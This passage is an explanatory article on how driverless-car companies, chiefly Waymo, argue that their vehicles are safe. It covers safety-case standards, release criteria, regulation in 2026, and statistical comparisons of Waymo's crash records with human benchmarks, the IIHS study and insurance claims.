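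Engineers have to rely more on reasons why a single error should not end the mission. If ENav picks a bad path, a limit on slip or suspension angle should stop the rover, and if the rover gets stuck anyway, people have time to work out an escape. This argument is good for rocks but weaker for sand, because the slip check reacts only once the wheels have begun to lose their grip. When Spirit got stuck in sand, engineers had time to work out an escape but could not free it.

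Too much caution can also lose science, because Perseverance's power source weakens every year and the team may not be able to make up a sol spent waiting. A rover team can therefore sensibly approve a drive that will probably stop halfway, or switch off a safety check for a day when it has good reason to think the ground is firm. NASA owns the rover, bears the loss if the decision is wrong, and gets the science if it is right. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has not agreed to take a risk in return for a benefit, so evidence that would justify a trial on Mars may not justify the same trial on a public street.

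## The argument that a driverless car is safe enough to release

A company needs good reasons to believe that its driverless cars are safe before it releases them onto public streets. Safety assurance means gathering and checking those reasons. Engineers usually set them out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

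Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, notes that industries have often turned to them after a disaster. For example, after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made the operators of offshore platforms argue in writing that each platform was safe.

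### Three sources of danger

Suppose a driverless taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. A loose connector may have disconnected the camera. The camera may have worked as designed but not been sensitive enough for the fading light. Or the neural network may have missed the pedestrian in a clear picture because its training examples included too few people in dark coats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate document for each of these causes.

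ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electronics and software, such as the loose connector. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid it. The last factor, called controllability, is hard to apply to a driverless car. A driver whose power steering fails can often still stop safely, but a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't, so the car has to control the hazard itself. According to Favarò and colleagues, experts were still discussing in 2023 how to count that ability.

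ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that hasn't broken but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a weak camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver treating a level 2 system as if it could drive alone. Much of the work is finding dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet, because engineers can only reduce risks they know about.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on networks like the one that missed the dark coat. It extends the other two documents to components that learn from data, where faults may come from wrong labels, training examples that don't represent the road, or changes in the world since training. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard.

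A crash may fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, if a network performs poorly in low light because it trained on few images taken in the dark, the cause is both an insufficient system and a fault in the training data.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics the case has to address, including easily forgotten ones such as towing and recharging. It does not prescribe how a company should lay out its argument or set a pass mark. Something is "acceptable" under UL 4600 if it is enough to achieve the overall level of risk that the safety case itself specifies.

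ISO 26262 sets no numerical safety target for the whole car either. It defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas. The company therefore has to choose its own target, explain why society should accept it, and show that the car meets it.

This flexibility is useful because a fixed driving test would soon be out of date, and companies could train their cars to pass it. But it also lets a company write an orderly safety case for meeting a weak target. The method works only if somebody with enough knowledge and independence challenges the target as well as the evidence.

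### A small safety case for stopped school buses

An invented example, which borrows from the template that Favarò and colleagues describe, shows how such an argument works for a single traffic rule. Its main claim is that a driverless taxi illegally passes a loading school bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters on the Austin streets where it operates.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
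| The target is strict enough | How often careful drivers pass loading buses, and how often children get hurt | Injuries are rare, so the link to harm is uncertain |
| The software recognises a loading bus | Labelled recordings in rain, in glare and behind traffic | The recordings may lack unusual buses |
| The car then stops in time and waits | Track tests and simulations, some with children running out | Engineers test only the scenes they think of |
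| If the software is unsure, a remote agent gives the right answer | Agents' scores on test pictures | The test pictures may be too easy |
| One failed part does not stop the car from obeying the rule | Tests with a camera or computer switched off | Several parts may fail together |

Waymo's template also has a column for counter-arguments, where the writers describe an alternative and explain why they rejected it. Here the obvious alternative is for the car to wait until the bus leaves, without asking anyone. The writers might reject this because a parked bus with faulty lights would then block the street for an hour.

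The assumption most likely to fail is the one about the remote agent. The chance that the car passes a bus by this route is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{unsure}) \times P(\text{agent wrong} \mid \text{unsure})$$

Suppose the software is unsure in one encounter out of 1,000, and agents answer one test question in 200 wrongly. Multiplying these rates gives one illegal pass in 200,000 encounters, which meets the target. But the calculation should use the agents' error rate on the pictures the software was unsure about, not on test pictures. The glare or the truck that hid the bus from the software may hide it from the agent too. If agents get one in ten of these harder questions wrong, the car illegally passes a bus once in 10,000 encounters, ten times the target rate.

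If each car in a fleet of 3,000 met one loading bus every school day, the fleet would make about three illegal passes every ten school days. A similar weak point failed in Austin in January 2026, when an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading. The company could strengthen the argument by testing agents on questions that real cars have sent.

### Why neural networks strain the method

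The second sub-claim depends on a neural network, which has no full specification to test against. Engineers can require a brake controller to reach a certain pressure within a tenth of a second and then test for that, but they can't list every pattern of pixels that a school bus can produce. They have to test a sample and hope that it is representative.

Requirements for the whole car can be incomplete too. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo looks for missing requirements by comparing its software's intended behavior with its actual behavior on the road or in simulation. This can reveal a missing requirement only after a situation that needs it has occurred in one of those settings.

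Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards concentrate on hazards that engineers have specifically identified and assume a person is supervising the vehicle. A driverless car on an open street will meet rare hazards that engineers did not identify, with no driver to respond to them.

Waymo tries to judge how many dangerous situations it still doesn't know about, partly from how often it discovers new ones. Statistics offers a simple way to do this, the Good–Turing estimate:

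$$P(\text{next one is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of dangerous situations recorded so far, and $n_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 10,000 situations and 50 types have occurred only once, about one in 200 future situations will be of a new type. Waymo doesn't say whether it uses this formula. The estimate doesn't measure how bad the new situations will be. It also assumes that the car will keep driving in the same kinds of places, so it is of little use for a first winter in a snowy city.

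Then there is retraining. As with the rover's drives, a short run without a failure proves little. If the true failure rate is a small number $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent encounters falls to 5 per cent when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For the school-bus target of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without an illegal pass. If it then retrains the network to recognise yellow construction vehicles better, the new version might mistake some school buses for construction vehicles, so strictly the company would have to start the count again.

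In practice, the safety argument for a new release doesn't have to start from nothing, because a slightly changed network probably drives much like the old one. Waymo uses data from earlier releases where it considers them still relevant, and it compares each new version with previous ones to find anything that has become worse. But engineers also need evidence that the earlier data are still relevant. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman warns that every software update, change of equipment or expansion into a new area can make a past record less reliable for predicting future safety.

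### What the usual safeguards leave unproven

Companies respond to these problems with several safeguards at once. The simplest is to restrict the operational design domain. A company that doubts its software in dense fog can exclude dense fog. Instead of proving that the car drives well in it, the company then has to prove that the car detects fog forming and reaches a safe place in time.

Scenario tests check how the software handles particular dangers. In Waymo's collision avoidance tests, another road user causes a conflict, for instance by turning across the taxi's path. Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a human driver who is never drunk or tired and always watches the danger. Waymo sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. The tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts, and Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the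 tests give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Koopman adds that NIEON reacts only once a conflict is visible, whereas a good human driver would already have slowed down near a playground or a chaotic crowd.

Simulation lets a company estimate how often a new release will crash before it has driven far. Waymo combines real collisions with simulated versions of near misses, then compares the predicted crash rate per million miles with a human benchmark for each level of severity. But if simulated cyclists always swerve out of the way, the software will look safer than it is.

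The onboard validation layer can reject a dangerous path while the car is driving, but it can't protect a pedestrian the whole system has failed to detect.

Staged release limits the damage if the other evidence turns out to be wrong. If a release causes $r$ injuries per million miles and drives $m$ million miles, the expected number of injuries is

$$H = r \times m$$

Suppose a company predicts 0.5 injuries per million miles, but the true rate could be four times as high. If it lets the new release drive only 200,000 miles at first, it should expect 0.1 injuries if the prediction is right and 0.4 if the true rate is four times as high. The company can stop there if the cars behave unexpectedly. But 200,000 miles will reveal only fairly common faults, since a fault that appears once every ten million miles has about a 2 per cent chance of showing up in that distance.

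The rest depends on monitoring after release, which is necessary because testing cannot anticipate every fault. Waymo's field safety team can suspend all or part of the service, but monitoring discovers some faults only after they have endangered somebody.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo's safety case aims to establish the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how industry standards define safety. US law also defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. Waymo outlined its methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and in 2025 Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues listed the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release.

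| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, weak performance, missing specifications and misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
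| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needlessly slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injuries, including newly discovered ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
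| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
| Field safety | Problems that appear once the cars are in service |

The list includes much more than crash rates. The impeded-progress criterion, for example, would cover cars that stall at dark traffic lights, as many did in the San Francisco blackout. Some criteria concern single events rather than averages, because a car with an excellent average could still do something outrageous at one junction.

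Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The person responsible for each method then writes a report on the new release, and a committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision. It can approve the release but limit the weather it drives in, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, and its total mileage. It can also divide that mileage unevenly between cities. For example, if the software can handle the heaviest rain in two cities but one gets far more heavy rain, the board may allow fewer miles there.

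No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up such different risks in a fully quantitative way, so Waymo's leaders weigh them together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Still, a single event has been enough to block or restrict a deployment in the past. Such judgement seems unavoidable for now, but outsiders can't tell whether a poor result on school buses would stop a release or whether a good collision rate could outweigh it.

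The paper also leaves out the numerical targets. Its stated reason is that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Waymo (2025) likewise says that companies have no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Even if so, Waymo could publish its own targets as a proposal. Without them, outsiders can see that Waymo asks sensible questions about safety, but not what results it requires before releasing a car.

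Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases in general, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a tidy argument can make weak evidence look stronger. Waymo added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments to its template partly in response to such criticism. The people who write the safety case are not the ones who run the tests, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them are internal to Waymo. Favarò and colleagues accept that a well-made argument doesn't mean the driving system is good.

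### What outsiders have checked, and what Tesla has published

TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's remote assistance, also audited its safety case programme. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors read its policies on how staff write claims and choose evidence, and interviewed employees to check that they followed them. The auditors found that the programme met both ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure and contents of safety cases, and an industry guideline from the AVSC. Waymo (2024) announced an earlier review of its work with emergency services.

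These audits make it less likely that Waymo wrote its safety case just for show. But the safety case audit covered how Waymo manages its argument. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention independent driving tests, or any judgement by the auditors on whether the targets are strict enough.

Tesla does not appear to have published a safety case for its taxis or criteria for releasing new software. It may well have a demanding internal process that it hasn't made public, since UL 4600 is voluntary and no federal rule requires a company to publish a safety case. Tesla does publish collision statistics and claims of improvement, such as the 25-fold figure for version 15 of Full Self-Driving. But collision statistics describe past driving and don't show why Tesla thought a new version, or a taxi with nobody on board to supervise it, was safe enough to release.

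### Is "safer than the average driver" enough?

Companies often suggest that driverless cars are safe enough once they crash less than people do. Engineers call this standard a positive risk balance. Koopman accepts it as a starting point but thinks it is far too weak on its own.

One problem is who counts as the average driver. Koopman (2024) points out that alcohol and other impairment play a part in 28 per cent of US road deaths, and speeding in 26 per cent. Suppose impaired drivers account for 2 per cent of all miles (an invented figure). The death rate for everyone else, compared with the overall average, is then

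$$\frac{1 - 0.28}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.73$$

A driverless car that matched the average driver would cause about 36 per cent more deaths per mile than unimpaired drivers do. A sober passenger might therefore be safer driving home than riding in one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes a similar point and describes Waymo's comparison with NIEON, a driver who is always attentive, as a stronger test.

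Koopman's main objection is that an average doesn't show who gets hurt. He imagines that all cars become autonomous overnight and US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, killed by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call those cars safe enough. He doesn't expect this to happen, but the example shows convincingly that the total number of deaths can't be the only thing that matters.

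He thinks the absence of unreasonable risk, as regulators apply it, is not enough either. A recall deals with an identifiable defect. If a whole fleet drove like average 18-year-olds, with quick reactions and poor judgement, the roads might become more dangerous without any single defect to recall.

Koopman would therefore set several minimum standards, and a good result on one could not make up for a failure on another. A car should be at least as safe overall as comparable cars with human drivers, and as good at avoiding crashes as a competent professional driver. It shouldn't shift risk onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians, break traffic law without a good reason, or behave in ways that would lose a person their licence. He would even count the extra traffic that cheap taxis may create. This is less persuasive as a condition of release, because people also benefit from trips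 they couldn't otherwise have made.

*Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* argues partly from public opinion, predicting that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. That may be right, but people can misjudge risk, so their reaction doesn't by itself show that a car is unsafe. The objection to shifting risk onto pedestrians doesn't depend on public opinion, because they would bear the extra risk without getting a ride in return.

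The best-known reply is that delay leads to more deaths. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled different dates for introducing driverless cars. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), they found that releasing cars that are only somewhat safer than people saves more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75 or 90 per cent improvement. This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but it doesn't address Koopman's example of the school crossing, because it too compares total deaths. It also assumes that a company can know its cars are somewhat safer, which is what a safety case has to establish.

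In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people bereaved or injured by road crashes, made a proposal intended to satisfy both sides. Before full commercial release, driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any single operating domain. Companies whose cars were two or four times safer could still run supervised pilot projects, which would meet part of RAND's objection. *Ten Times Safer*, whose author helped with the proposal, supports it but identifies a serious difficulty with the requirement for every domain.

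Deaths are too rare to compare one domain at a time. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the earlier calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse, and three billion to show that it was ten times better. No company could collect this much evidence separately for night driving in one city and for rain in another.

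Testing many domains also produces false alarms. If a regulator examines 20 domains and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a good car, the chance of at least one wrong failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Koopman's list of minimum standards has the same weakness if regulators judge each one by a small number of events. Changing Lanes suggests judging each domain by more frequent events, such as injuries, insurance claims and illegal manoeuvres. That approach seems better, and it suits school buses well because regulators can count illegal passes instead of waiting for a car to hit a child.

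### What the law demands before release

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. Koopman (2023) told the San Francisco County Transportation Authority that this system doesn't address how well a computer drives. Recalls come only after reports of problems on the road, and states let computers drive without the driving skills test that a teenager has to pass. In July 2026 Changing Lanes wrote that Congress still had not agreed on oversight, and that the federal regulator was withdrawing voluntary safety programmes.

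States can add their own conditions. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain in which a company may deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. On 21 November 2025 the department approved a larger domain for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. A company that changes its domain in California therefore needs new permission. This fits the logic of a safety case, because evidence from one environment may not hold in another.

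The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries with self-certification can also use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case and run an audited safety management system. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on it after release.

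As with UL 4600, there is no simple pass mark. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests. But under Regulation 185 an authority must examine the argument before it approves the vehicle, whereas a US manufacturer can keep its argument private. The quality of the system will depend on how much the examiners understand and how willing they are to refuse approval. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, officials were still revising their guidance on interpreting the rules.

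Adoption has not made the rules binding everywhere. Connected Automated Driving expected them to take effect within about a month, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The dates may refer to different documents, since a UN Regulation usually takes longer to come into force than a Global Technical Regulation. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must write the Global Technical Regulation into its own law before anyone can enforce it. The United States supported the new rules, but its support doesn't change what a company must prove before it releases a car in Texas. Approval of a vehicle under the UN Regulation also doesn't automatically permit driverless operation on public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully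 autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further, at least in law, because the government itself must authorise a vehicle as self-driving. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government will judge vehicles against a statement of safety principles. It published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 9 September.

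Most of the British system is not yet in operation. The parts of the Act that allow permits for automated taxi and bus services have taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) says that the full framework should follow by late 2027 and that the principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance. A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) found that they had listed none by June.

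The British and UN standards are both stricter than "safer than the average driver", because a careful and competent driver is sober and attentive. Changing Lanes objects that human driving kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, so matching it would be no achievement, but many of those deaths involve drunk or speeding drivers, who are neither careful nor competent. The standards are also hard to apply in practice, because no crash database separates the miles driven by careful and competent drivers from everyone else's. Regulators will have to rely on a model such as NIEON, or decide case by case what such a driver would have done.

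## What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo estimates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury. Waymo can count its own crashes but has to estimate the human figure, so these percentages depend on how it makes that estimate.

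### The federal crash reports

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires a report if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of a crash. At first the order covered any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

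NHTSA relaxed the rule on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report all injury crashes, but they now have to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, it involved no other vehicle, or the automated car struck something. Waymo (2025) explains that it stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with the rate for human drivers because no data on human drivers' crashes follow the same rule.

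One such report, in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, concerns a Waymo taxi in Atlanta in September 2026. A car hit the taxi from behind while it was waiting at a red light at 3:46 a.m., and the taxi's passenger alleged a moderate injury. In another report, from October, a pickup truck going the wrong way down a one-way street turned, and its trailer hit a stationary Waymo car. The passenger went to hospital with minor injuries, according to The Machine Record. Both count as injury crashes under Waymo's method, which includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

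Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it may favour Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge after a routing error. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. If nothing touched the Waymo car, this crash would not count against it. The article found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. A car that stops in a bad place can still cause a crash between other vehicles.

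### Building the human benchmark

To estimate how often people crash, Waymo starts with police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. When a Waymo car collides with another car, Waymo counts only its own, so the human rate has to be per vehicle too. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate.

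Waymo excludes freeways from the data on human drivers because it has driven few miles on them. It then makes two corrections that raise the human injury-crash rate.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police are not told about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those comparisons.

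The second is for location. Taxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Waymo divides each city into areas of about half a square mile and calculates

$$R = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $i$ and $r_i$ is the human crash rate there. In data up to July 2024, this raised the human rate for injury crashes by 29 per cent.

Waymo currently reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The table shows the effect of removing the corrections, assuming the location correction still adds 29 per cent.

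| Corrections to the human rate | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.77 | 82% |
| Location only | 2.56 | 74% |
| Unreported crashes only | 2.92 | 77% |
| Neither | 1.99 | 66% |

Both corrections seem justified, though the 32 per cent is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Even without either correction, Waymo's cars have about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers do.

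Other differences are harder to correct for. People crash more often late at night, but the mileage data don't include the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars.

### About three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. The expected number at the human rate is therefore

$$\frac{55}{0.948} \approx 58$$

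which leaves about three that actually happened. The percentages for each city imply where they were.

| City | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | About 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | About 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | About 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | About 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | About 2 | 0 |

San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on the city's benchmark.

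Three is a small number, and luck could easily have made it one or six. If serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.62 to 8.77 over this distance. (This is the 95 per cent confidence interval, from a method that would capture the true average at least 95 per cent of the time.) The reduction is then between

$$1 - \frac{8.77}{58} \approx 85\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \frac{0.62}{58} \approx 99\%$$

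This interval allows only for luck in Waymo's count, and not for errors in the benchmark.

Some serious crashes may also be missing. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three missing cases would lower the reduction to 90 per cent. Crashes that Waymo could hardly have prevented also affect the figure. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after the period that the data cover, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the oncoming lane and struck a Waymo car. One more case like this would lower the reduction from 95 per cent to 93. A few crashes can therefore change the exact percentage, but a large reduction is not in doubt unless the benchmark is badly wrong.

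A rising percentage does not necessarily mean better software. Waymo reported a 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes up to March 2026, or 47 fewer, which implies that about three occurred. The figure then rose to 95 per cent because the fleet drove another 50 million miles without adding a confirmed case.

The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is based on much larger numbers: about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. Waymo announced in September 2026 that the data were "unequivocal" and that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This claim is too strong, because 841 is the difference between a count and an estimate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510.

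Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Of those 31 crashes, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

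### Which crashes Waymo avoids

The reduction is not the same for every kind of crash.

| Injury crashes, by type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

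Waymo's record is best for single-vehicle crashes, which depend most on its own driving, and worst for front-to-rear crashes, which the driver behind can usually best prevent. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

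Other drivers seem to hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars. If the many rear-end crashes happened because Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise people, the rate should be higher than for human-driven cars. Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, based on 56.7 million miles, found that its cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of 11 crash types. The evidence is weaker because Waymo writes the crash descriptions, and the other drivers might describe the crashes differently.

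### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues collected every report from 2021 to 2024 about level 4 vehicles from Waymo and other companies, which gave them 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not real crashes or occurred while a person was driving. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

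Three researchers removed the automated-car crashes that people would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. A deployed airbag always counted, but a complaint of pain usually did not if the person then left the scene. At least two of the researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They kept only 159 of the 736 crashes, including doubtful ones.

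Only Waymo published enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same metropolitan areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the much more impressive 95 per cent, because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's covers only serious injuries and deaths. The results for injury crashes are more comparable.

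| | Waymo's data | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Waymo includes more minor injuries for its own cars and raises the human rate to match, while the IIHS researchers discard minor cases. They find nearly the same reduction, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of either method. But the studies share about 50 million miles, so they are not independent tests of the cars.

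The IIHS and Waymo results differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent lower than the human one. IIHS compared Waymo cars that drove mostly within the city with human drivers across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Its human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that gap, and location probably explains much of the rest. The official mileage for the San Francisco region rose by 29 per cent from 2023 to 2024, while crashes fell by 4 per cent. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting. If the mileage is too high, the human crash rate is too low, and the 35 per cent understates Waymo's advantage.

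Comparisons across broad regions may also make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of its crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe whether a human or a computer is driving.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's crash rate in Austin as 4 per cent higher than the human rate. This is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anything from 87 per cent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate there was 84 per cent below the human rate, according to its own data.

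The results for cyclists are uncertain too. IIHS counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's larger dataset shows a clear reduction in crashes that injure cyclists.

### The insurance claims

Claims for compensation provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares liability claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo worked on the study with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and reports that claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower and claims for bodily injury 92 per cent lower.

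Liability claims are a better guide to fault than crash counts, because people generally make them against the driver they blame. If someone hits a Waymo car from behind at a red light, a claim against Waymo would normally fail. The study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from driving newer cars.

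The injury result depends on very few cases. Waymo had two bodily injury claims when about 26 were expected, which is compatible with a reduction of 72 to 99 per cent. NBC Bay Area reported that some safety experts warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few miles. Waymo employees also helped write the study. Still, neither Waymo nor the police decide whether someone makes a claim, so it is valuable that the claims agree with the crash data.

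### What the miles show about deaths

Deaths are much harder to assess. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. The rule from the school-bus example, $n \approx 3/p$, gives about 275 million miles at the US rate at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

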